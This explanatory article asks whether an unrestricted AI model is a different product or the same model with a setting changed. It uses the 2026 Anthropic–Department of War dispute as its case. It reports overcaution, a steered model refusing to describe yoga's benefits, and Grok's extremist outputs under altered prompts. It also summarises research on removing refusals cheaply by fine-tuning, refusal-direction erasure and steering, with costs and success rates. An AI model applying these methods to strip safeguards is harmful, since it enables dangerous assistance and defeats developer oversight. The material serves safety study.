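# Is a differently aligned AI model a different product, or the same model with a setting changed?

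## What separates a safety-trained model from an unrestricted one?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. A model with this training is called safety-trained, and a version of the same model that lacks some or all of the restrictions is called unrestricted. Whether the two are the same product matters to anyone who buys, regulates or is responsible for such a system. In February 2026, a dispute between the US government and one developer made this question a practical problem.

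In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense took that September) began talks with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about a new deployment of the model. It told the company to drop all its restrictions on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence business, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later, in the *Statement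 from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On 27 February Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models, and ordered the designation. Two federal courts have since disagreed over whether the department acted lawfully. The case that Anthropic lost was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

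The changes Anthropic would have had to make to comply depend on where its restrictions were, and understanding that requires knowing something about how developers make a model.

### Weights, pretraining and post-training

Mechanically, a language model is a very large function. It takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inside of a model as layers of connected nodes that pass information from one layer to the next. The strength of each connection is a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and they stay fixed when training ends. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, but they are stored as a file, which its holder can copy, alter or restrict access to.

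In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text, and the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of chemistry. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions in the same style, and it has no consistent habit of refusing. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on much smaller sets of material, such as sample conversations and ratings of which of two answers is better. From this material the model learns both how to act as an assistant and what to decline.

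Post-training produces these refusals by adjusting the same weights that already encode the model's knowledge of chemistry and grammar. Developers don't write the refusals as rules, and the model file has no separate section for them.

Post-training gives a model its refusals and a growing part of its skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in initial training. Someone who wants a capable unrestricted variant would therefore normally start with the post-trained model and try to remove only the refusals, because the base model has no refusals but also lacks the skill that post-training adds.

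### Where a restriction can sit

Developers can restrict a model at six or more points, from its training text to the contract they sell it under.

| Where the restriction sits | What someone alters to change it | Do the model's weights differ afterwards? | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text the model learns from, for example by leaving out papers on dangerous viruses | Yes, from the base model onward | The developer, by repeating pretraining; a holder of the weights can only try to teach the missing material later |
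| Post-training | The weights, through further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) | Yes | The developer; anyone else who holds the weights; customers, if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service |
| Steering | The model's internal activity while it runs | No | Whoever runs the model and can reach its internals |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that come before a user's conversation | No | The developer, and often the business that builds a service on the model |
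| Classifiers | Separate AI systems that check requests or answers and can block or redirect them | No, though a classifier has weights of its own | Whoever operates the service |
| Usage policy | The contract terms on what a customer may do | No | The parties to the contract |

Developers can restrict a model by filtering its pretraining data, so that it cannot explain a technique because it never learned it, rather than because it was trained to refuse. Removing this restriction requires adding the missing knowledge, which makes "setting" an awkward word for it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied such filtering in open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It also combined filtering with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to move towards harmful output. The combination held up against attacks that feed the model worked examples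 in the prompt.

Steering makes it harder to say whether two models differ in their weights. As a model runs, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and an operator can add a fixed list *v* to those numbers to push the model towards or away from refusing. This leaves the stored weights unchanged. If a layer computes *Wh + b*, where *h* is its input and *W* and *b* are weights, steering changes its output to *Wh + b + v*. Overwriting the stored *b* with *b + v* gives exactly the same output without steering. The two models therefore answer identically, although the operator has changed the stored weights in only one of them.

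A system prompt is ordinary text that an operator can use to tell the model that it is serving toxicologists, or that it must never discuss medication. The prompt works only because post-training taught the model to follow such instructions, so it loosens or tightens behaviour within the range that training left open.

Developers use classifiers because determined users can get past a model's trained refusals. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) divides classifiers by position. One type reads the user's request and can block it before it reaches the main model. The other judges the request and answer together, so it can catch a harmful exchange that began with an innocent-looking request. Some classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The November 2025 second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes classifiers as a layer that developers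 add at deployment, on top of training, on the grounds that one flawed defence can catch what another misses.

The expression *p(y | s, x; w)* describes a model's behaviour as the probability of answer *y*, given system prompt *s*, request *x* and weights *w*. Filtering the training data and post-training change *w*, while rewriting the system prompt changes *s*. Steering changes neither, but alters the calculations that produce *y*. A classifier is separate from the expression. It checks *x*, *y* or both, and determines whether the user sees *y*. The usage policy is not part of the expression either, so a copy of Claude under a contractual ban computes the same probabilities as a copy without one.

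How much someone can change depends mostly on who holds the weights. A member of the public using a chatbot through a website controls almost none of these layers. A business customer can usually write a system prompt and, if it is large enough, negotiate terms. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can fine-tune, steer, rewrite the system prompt and leave out the classifiers, often for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall such models after release.

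### What "without guardrails" could have meant

The California court's order, dated 27 August 2026, lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: alignment training, real-time safeguards, and the usage policy. The department, however, mostly used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers that it had run through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents and certain languages and dialects. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its parallel case in Washington, attributes the handling of classified material to training. So the department already had a variant of Claude with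 some of its refusals loosened before the argument about removing restrictions began.

Each of the court's layers gives "Claude without guardrails" a different meaning.

At the level of alignment training, it means a model with different weights. The district court accepted Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static and that nobody can update it like conventional software; Anthropic has to train a new model and swap it for the old one. ("New" here need not mean built from nothing, since further training of existing weights also produces a new file.)

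The department had few real-time safeguards left to remove from Claude Gov. On the commercial model, these systems detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Removing a restriction from the usage policy means deleting sentences. By January 2026 the department's version already permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and it had always contained the two bans in dispute. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model.

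The negotiations concerned this last layer, and the two sides traded drafts of contract language. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein read the threat the same way in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), written the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. He distinguished a demand for the unchanged Claude model on new terms from a demand that Anthropic retrain it, and thought the first more likely. The two demands have quite different legal consequences.

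The terms used in the dispute made this hard for outsiders to see. Amodei called the two contract terms "safeguards" and wrote of threats to force their removal, which sounds like a technical change. Anthropic's brief used "safety guardrails" for the differences in training between Claude Gov and the commercial model. Rozenshtein used "guardrails" for both the contract terms and the training, only sometimes adding a word such as "contractual" to show which he meant.

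The distinction mattered in practice at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and some of its prompts were refused. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to enable uses that suited the CDC's mission. The district court mentions the episode only to reject it as evidence of malice, and does not specify whether the refusals came from training or from a classifier. Either way, a legitimate customer with a legitimate purpose was refused. The Pentagon could also have found a gap between what its contract allowed and what the model would do. Claude Gov might still have declined some tasks because of its training even if both clauses had been struck out, and it might have carried out a forbidden task on request while they were in force, because the contract has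 no effect on what the model computes.

The two bans also had different purposes. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance chiefly as a threat to democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current systems are too unreliable to run them, and he said that Anthropic had offered the department joint research to improve this. Removing the weapons ban would change what the department may do with the model without making the model more reliable.

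### Three senses of "same model"

People who disagree about whether two versions are "the same model" may be talking about the weights, the behaviour or the product, and the answer may differ for each.

An engineer can check whether two models have the same weights by comparing their files number by number. Deleting two clauses from Claude's contract leaves the weights unchanged, while retraining Claude changes them. The comparison is exact, but it reveals little of what a buyer cares about. Operators routinely round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it can run on cheaper hardware, which changes nearly every number but often barely affects the answers. A new system prompt can change the answers a great deal without changing the weights at all.

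Two models behave the same way if they are equally likely to give any particular answer to a given request. The definition uses probabilities because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in two ways. Whether two models meet it depends on which requests are compared. A safety-trained model and its unrestricted variant might agree on ten thousand questions about spreadsheets and differ on twenty about pathogens, in which case an accountant could reasonably call them the same model and a biosecurity official could reasonably disagree. Nobody can try every request, so in practice the claim is that two versions matched on the requests somebody tried. The Department of War's approval process also tests a sample of requests. The district court noted that before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the department and outside cloud providers give it prompts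 that imitate real tasks and compare the results with those of other models and of people.

An AI product can include not only the model's weights, or access to them, but also the classifiers, support, name and terms of use. Anthropic relied on this broader sense when it told the appeals court in Washington that it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. On that view, the terms are part of the product, as a warranty might be. Rozenshtein expected the government to answer that Claude without the terms is "the same model with the same weights and the same capabilities". Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing what it offers customers, while the government would be describing the model file and what it can do.

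These senses already applied differently to Claude Gov before anyone argued about them. Its training differs from the commercial model's, so its weights do too. Its behaviour differs at least on classified material, and Anthropic sells it under a name that marks it as both Claude and something separate. In February, the Pentagon was probably asking Anthropic to delete two clauses from the terms of use, which would leave the weights and behaviour unchanged. On that reading, it was asking for a different product only if the terms of use are part of what Anthropic sells. A demand for retraining would have concerned the weights and behaviour as well.

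## How cheaply can refusals and values be changed?

Retraining Claude for the Department of War need not have taken much work, because a developer can start from the existing weights and change them only slightly. Researchers have removed most of a very large model's refusals for less than $500. xAI has shifted the political opinions of its chatbot, Grok, by editing a few sentences of Grok's instructions.

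An operator can change a model's refusals and values by rewriting the system prompt, steering the model while it runs, or fine-tuning it on new examples. These methods differ in price, the access they require, and how long the change lasts. Researchers have measured the removal of refusals far more often than changes in values, which here means the views and character a model expresses in its answers.

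### Prompting

Rewriting a system prompt takes almost no time or money. The change takes effect from the next conversation, and restoring the old text reverses it. A new prompt can change the opinions a model expresses because the model learned in pretraining to continue text by people of every political persuasion, and learned in post-training to adopt the manner its operator asks for.

In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, one question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt from May, Grok declined to say without neutral statistics. By 6 July xAI had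 told it to be "politically incorrect", and under that prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. If the reporters ran every prompt on the same version of the model, the prompts alone explain the difference.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, sometimes ordered such changes in public. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates (WUSF, 2025). On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described a new instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

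The prompts' effects were less precise than Musk wanted. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI also sold businesses a version called "Unprompted Grok", without the editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, as The Decoder noted, which suggests that much of the public version's slant came from the prompt rather than the weights.

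In the same week, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update on 7 July that had restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The Decoder instead connects the posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect, and PolitiFact dates the change in instructions to the weekend of 4 July. On either account, Grok's expressed values changed drastically without anyone needing to change its weights.

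xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" prompt, issued different instructions on 11 July and brought an earlier version back on 15 July. Such a prompt binds only people who have to use the model through the operator's service, since anyone who runs the weights themselves can delete it.

### Steering

In steering research, a "direction" is a fixed pattern across the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. If *h* is the list of these numbers at some point in the model and *r* is the direction, written as a list of the same length, the dot product *r · h* measures how much of the pattern is present. An operator who knows which direction goes with a behaviour can raise or lower that amount.

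Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction from the models' internal activity, refusals fell sharply and the models produced harmful answers. When they added the direction, models began to refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these results show that the direction is a cause of refusal in these models and doesn't merely accompany it.

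Refusals are easy to remove in large part because a model's decision to decline a request is fairly separate from its knowledge of the subject. Someone can suppress the decision and leave most of the knowledge in place.

Editing a model's stored weights can have exactly the same effect as erasing the direction or adding a fixed list of numbers. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction this way with a one-off edit, which required no training and no examples of harmful answers.

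The edit worked better on some model families than others. On a standard test of 159 harmful requests, it got past refusals about 80% of the time in three of Alibaba's Qwen models. In three of Meta's Llama 2 models, it succeeded only 4% to 23% of the time with Meta's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 61% to 80% of the time without it. The prompt therefore preserved many of Llama 2's refusals after the edit, but whoever runs the model can remove it.

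A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. It found that each kind had its own direction. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, but erasing a direction left parts of the refusal behaviour intact. One direction may therefore be enough to turn refusals up or down in general, while removing refusals completely may require several.

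Researchers have also steered character traits in models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that takes a trait's name and a plain-English description, then compares a model's internal activity in answers that show the trait with its activity in answers that don't. The difference is the trait's "persona vector". The researchers tested the method on two small open-weight models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights. They focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. When they added the vectors for the three main traits, the models began to discuss unethical acts, flatter the user and invent information.

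They also fine-tuned models on data that gave them bad traits, then steered against those traits. This reversed the change in character but made the models less capable. Steering during the fine-tuning instead, so that the models did not acquire the traits, caused little or no loss on a common test of general knowledge.

In the experiments, system prompts that encouraged a trait activated its persona vector before the model began to answer. An operator who writes "be flattering" in the prompt may therefore be changing much the same thing inside the model as one who steers it by adding the flattery vector.

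The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a follow-up by other researchers that extracted ten vectors, two for each of the five personality dimensions psychologists commonly use, and found that they could be combined. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* reports that in several open-weight models the whole manner of a helpful assistant is linked to one direction. These are broad traits, however. Making a model ruder is very different from changing its view of, say, domestic surveillance while leaving its other views alone, and none of these experiments attempted anything so specific.

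Steering is the method that most resembles changing a setting, because the operator can choose how strongly to apply it and can turn it off. It takes few resources once someone has found the direction. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell a model as a service do not normally give their customers.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requires changing only how it responds to requests, since it usually has the relevant knowledge already. Trainers often reduce the cost further by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones.

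Two studies from October 2023 showed that a model's refusals could be removed cheaply. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main models. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds not among the examples. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the refusals. Another ten examples, with no openly harmful content, had a similar effect, so screening customers' training data for harmful material would not necessarily catch them.

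Qi and colleagues also found that training on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though to a lesser degree. They suggested that this happens because a model can lose some of what it learned before when it learns something new, and because training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to decline requests. A business could therefore buy a safety-trained model, fine-tune it for customer service and weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing.

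In the other study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) altered what was then the most capable open-weight model, which has 70 billion weights. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI models run on. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam went from 62% to 63%, so removing nearly all the refusals caused no evident loss of ability.

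In *Badllama 3*, published in mid-2024, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from a newer 70-billion-weight Llama model in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50 in computing. The fall from $200 is partly a matter of accounting, because the earlier figure included the cost of producing the training examples and Volkov reused existing ones. Volkov also pointed out that the result can be shared as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes. The model itself takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than a thousand times as much. Someone who already has the model can attach the file and remove the refusals at once.

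Work from 2026 finds much the same weakness in newer models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests, depending on the test, after light fine-tuning on harmful examples. A Qwen model twice the size lost its refusals in a similar way. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) trained open models on harmless data designed to weaken refusals, which cut their safety scores by more than 60% on average, a larger effect than ordinary harmless fine-tuning had. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on a single prompt, with no example answer, was enough to remove refusals.

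Changing refusals also cost little in a far larger model, Kimi K2.5. In April 2026, a group from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions published a safety evaluation of the model, which Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes as the strongest open-weight language model at the time. One researcher fine-tuned it in about ten hours of work, using less than $500 of computing. Its refusals fell from 100% to 5% while it kept its core capabilities, according to another summary of the study, *Automated draft from LLL*.

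A change made by fine-tuning lasts until someone changes the weights again, and every copy of the file includes it. The person who holds the file may be able to reverse it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning. The method takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it into the weakened model's weights, with no further training. This is the reverse of the edit that Arditi and colleagues described. However, nobody can apply the repair to copies that other people hold.

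### Has removal become harder?

By 2026, the developer of one method for removing refusals had reported that the standard edit, which erases a refusal direction from the weights, increasingly failed on new models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young applied the same methods with the same limited effort to each model, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused.

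Whether the newer model was harder to alter depended on the model family. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than its predecessor. After a different kind of edit that does not use directions, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. OLMo, a family of research models, was the only one in which the increase under direction-based edits was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. In Google's Gemma, the apparent increase came from requests for malicious code. On the other sets of requests, which are publicly available, the newer Gemma model was easier to alter.

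Young's models had between 4 and 32 billion weights. Because the effort was fixed, the results don't show how well a patient attacker would do. They are still evidence against any general claim that newer safety training has solved the problem, and against the claim that one method works on every model.

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report a comparable result at a much larger scale in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* They edited a 320-billion-weight version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests and detected no loss of ability. Erasing a random direction instead had no effect, so the result was specific to refusal. However, the edit had to suit the model's newer design. The form used on older models achieved less than a tenth of the reduction, with no sign that it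 had failed. Some refusals concerning violence, sexual content and hate survived every version of the edit that Shi and colleagues tried.

Changing a newer model's refusals and values can take more skill without costing much more money. Some developers now train models to resist such changes, with mixed results.

Most people who want an unrestricted variant do not need the skill to make one, because they can download one that somebody else has made. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their restrictions removed. Uploaders write the labels themselves, and the quality of the models varies. But Stokel-Walker also describes tests from September in which Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions and found that the model then complied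 with every harmful request in the set. That looks more complete than what Shi and colleagues achieved, although they used a different version of the model and different requests.

### A removal run against a training run

Kimi K2.5 allows a rough comparison between the cost of removing refusals and the cost of training the model. Moonshot AI made it by continuing the pretraining of an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text or images), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*. The model has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's technical summary. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight used.

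| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the continued pretraining | 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ | Moonshot AI's figures and the rule of thumb |
| GPU time | About 2 million hours | Assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each GPU |
| Cost of the continued pretraining | About $4 million | Assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour |
| Cost of removing most refusals | Under $500 | The April 2026 safety evaluation |
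| Removal as a share of training | About 1/8,000, or 0.0125% | $500 ÷ $4 million |

The true share is probably smaller, since the $4 million excludes the original pretraining of Kimi K2, all post-training, failed experiments and salaries. But the $500 excludes the researcher's time. Ten hours at an assumed $100 an hour would raise the cost of the removal to $1,500, or about one part in 2,700. If the GPUs ran half as efficiently during training as assumed in the table, training would cost twice as much and the share would halve. With any of these adjustments, the removal still costs far less than 1% of what training costs.

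The ratio partly reflects how expensive pretraining is. Fine-tuning a model to draft insurance letters might also cost a few hundred dollars, and most people would not conclude from the low cost that the new version and the original were interchangeable. Removing refusals is unusual because it requires teaching the model so little. An insurer has to supply examples of good letters, while the Llama 2 and Kimi experiments mostly uncovered abilities that the developers had already paid for.

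### Who can make the change

Outsiders can do most of this only if they have the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. With an open-weight model, they can use every method described here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that releasing the weights also permanently ends the developer's ability to control access or improve the safeguards.

A fine-tuning service gives outsiders much less access than public weights do. They send in examples, and the developer trains the model on its own machines without releasing the weights. Qi and colleagues showed that this was enough to remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another team that did the same to a closed model. It adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. A developer that runs the service can inspect the examples,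 test the resulting model and shut it down, though inspection and testing sometimes miss problems.

The developer can remove a model's refusals or train a version without them, because it has the weights, the training data and the staff who installed the refusals. Besides Claude Gov, Anthropic supplies some customers with another less restricted model, Mythos. Baptista and Chen, in a wire report on GLM-5.3, describe it as a version of Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. A government department that uses Claude as a service, without access to the weights, could not make such a version itself and would have to get Anthropic to do it.

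## What else changes in the model when its refusals or values change?

Calling an unrestricted variant "the same model with a setting changed" implies that the change is small and that the rest of the model stays the same, much as turning down a phone's volume doesn't affect its camera. The first claim fits the fact that removing refusals takes few resources. That fact is no evidence for the second claim, because a small change can have wide effects.

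The answer may also differ between refusals and values. Retraining Claude to help analyse surveillance data about Americans would remove a refusal, while retraining it to regard such surveillance as justified would replace a value and might change its answers on subjects where it had never refused anything. Researchers usually study refusals by erasing the refusal direction from a model's weights (abliteration) or by fine-tuning the model to comply. They often study values by fine-tuning a model on examples of bad conduct and then asking it about other subjects.

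### How much post-training adds

The main theoretical support for the "setting" view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. They argued that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment, by which they meant post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If they are right, post-training mostly selects among things the model can already do, and changing that selection should leave its abilities intact.

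The hypothesis was hard to test because Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a length. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, when the program can use a model's weights for free:

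*C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }*

Here *T* is the task, *δ* is the target score, *θ* is the model's weights, and *P* is a program containing whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

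A program of only 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on school maths problems to 72%. Without such help, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 3% and 30%. The smallest model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, before its maths score levelled off. After the developers had post-trained the models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had therefore already supplied much of what longer programs added, although its data included practice material for the same tests, which may explain part of the effect.

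In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) adapted only the last step of a pretrained model, which turns its internal activity into a choice of words. The adapted model still did worse than the fully post-trained model, particularly on maths and on a test of truthfulness, so they concluded that post-training adds more than this step can capture. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other methods reach higher scores with shorter programs. The shortfall may therefore be due as much to the method as to the depth of post-training.

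Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured maths, translation and instruction-following, not refusals, but the size of a refusal edit is easy to estimate. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the direction that specifies the edit is a list of 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each. The weights take up about 28 gigabytes, so the edit can be specified with less than a millionth as much data as the model contains and, by that measure, is small enough to call a setting.

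### What stays when the refusals go

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after removing their refusals. They used Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals by erasing the refusal direction or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

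They then tested each model's compliance by asking it 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They tested its dangerous knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related science, which are harmless in themselves. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that refusals would not lower the score. To measure the quality of its ordinary answers, they had another AI model grade its replies to 100 trivia questions. The results for biology in four of the Llama models were as follows.

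| Llama model | Version | Complied with dangerous questions | Knowledge score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | Original | 2% | 57% | 80% |
| | Direction erased | 67% | 56% | 81% |
| | Fine-tuned | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| 8 billion | Original | 0% | 73% | 93% |
| | Direction erased | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| | Fine-tuned | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | Original | 18% | 82% | 97% |
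| | Direction erased | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| | Fine-tuned | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| 405 billion | Original | 3% | 85% | 97% |
| | Fine-tuned | 80% | 85% | 92% |

The knowledge scores barely moved at any size. Erasing the direction also left the quality of answers alone, while fine-tuning lowered it by 22 points in the smallest model and 5 in the largest. (The researchers could not erase the direction in the 405-billion-weight model with their equipment.)

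Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how dangerous each version was by multiplying its compliance by its knowledge score. They call the difference between the estimates for the altered and original versions the safety gap. For the fine-tuned models in the table, the gap grows from about 0.32 at 1 billion weights to 0.65 at 405 billion, because a larger model can supply more information once it stops refusing. The 70-billion-weight model falls slightly below the trend, at 0.49, because the original version already answered many of the questions.

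The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the dangerous biology questions before anyone altered it, so it had few refusals to remove. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples lowered compliance to 51%. In the largest Qwen model, erasing the direction raised compliance from 21% to 98% without changing the biology or quality scores.

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request internally as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models at two points as they processed a request. At the last word of the request, the activity depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it. At the end of the standard markers that follow a user's message, it depended mainly on whether the model would refuse.

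Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the first point and tested it by steering. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In a discussion under a companion post with the same title, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply prompt words of refusal.

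Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the models' internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately in some layers of a model, across five model families. An operator could use the harmfulness signal to screen requests to an unrestricted variant. A filter that Zhao and colleagues built from this signal in one Qwen model caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 18% for a separate classifier from Meta.

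These results favour the "setting" view of refusals. They have less bearing on values, because recognising harm is different from wanting to avoid it.

### What removing refusals costs

In tests, altered models lose more on harder tasks than on trivia and multiple-choice questions, which are fairly undemanding. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, altered a 20-billion-weight military model made by their own company, EdgeRunner AI. US Army veterans had written 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that models tend to refuse. The original model answered 3% of them, and a version with the refusal direction partly erased answered 69.5%. That version's scores on other military tasks were on average 2% lower than the original's.

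Removing most of the remaining refusals harmed performance much more. A version that answered 93% of the questions did 14% worse on the military tasks, and stronger edits reduced performance further without raising the answer rate. Scores on school maths hardly changed at any level of removal, but scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13% in the 69.5% version and 17% in the 93% version.

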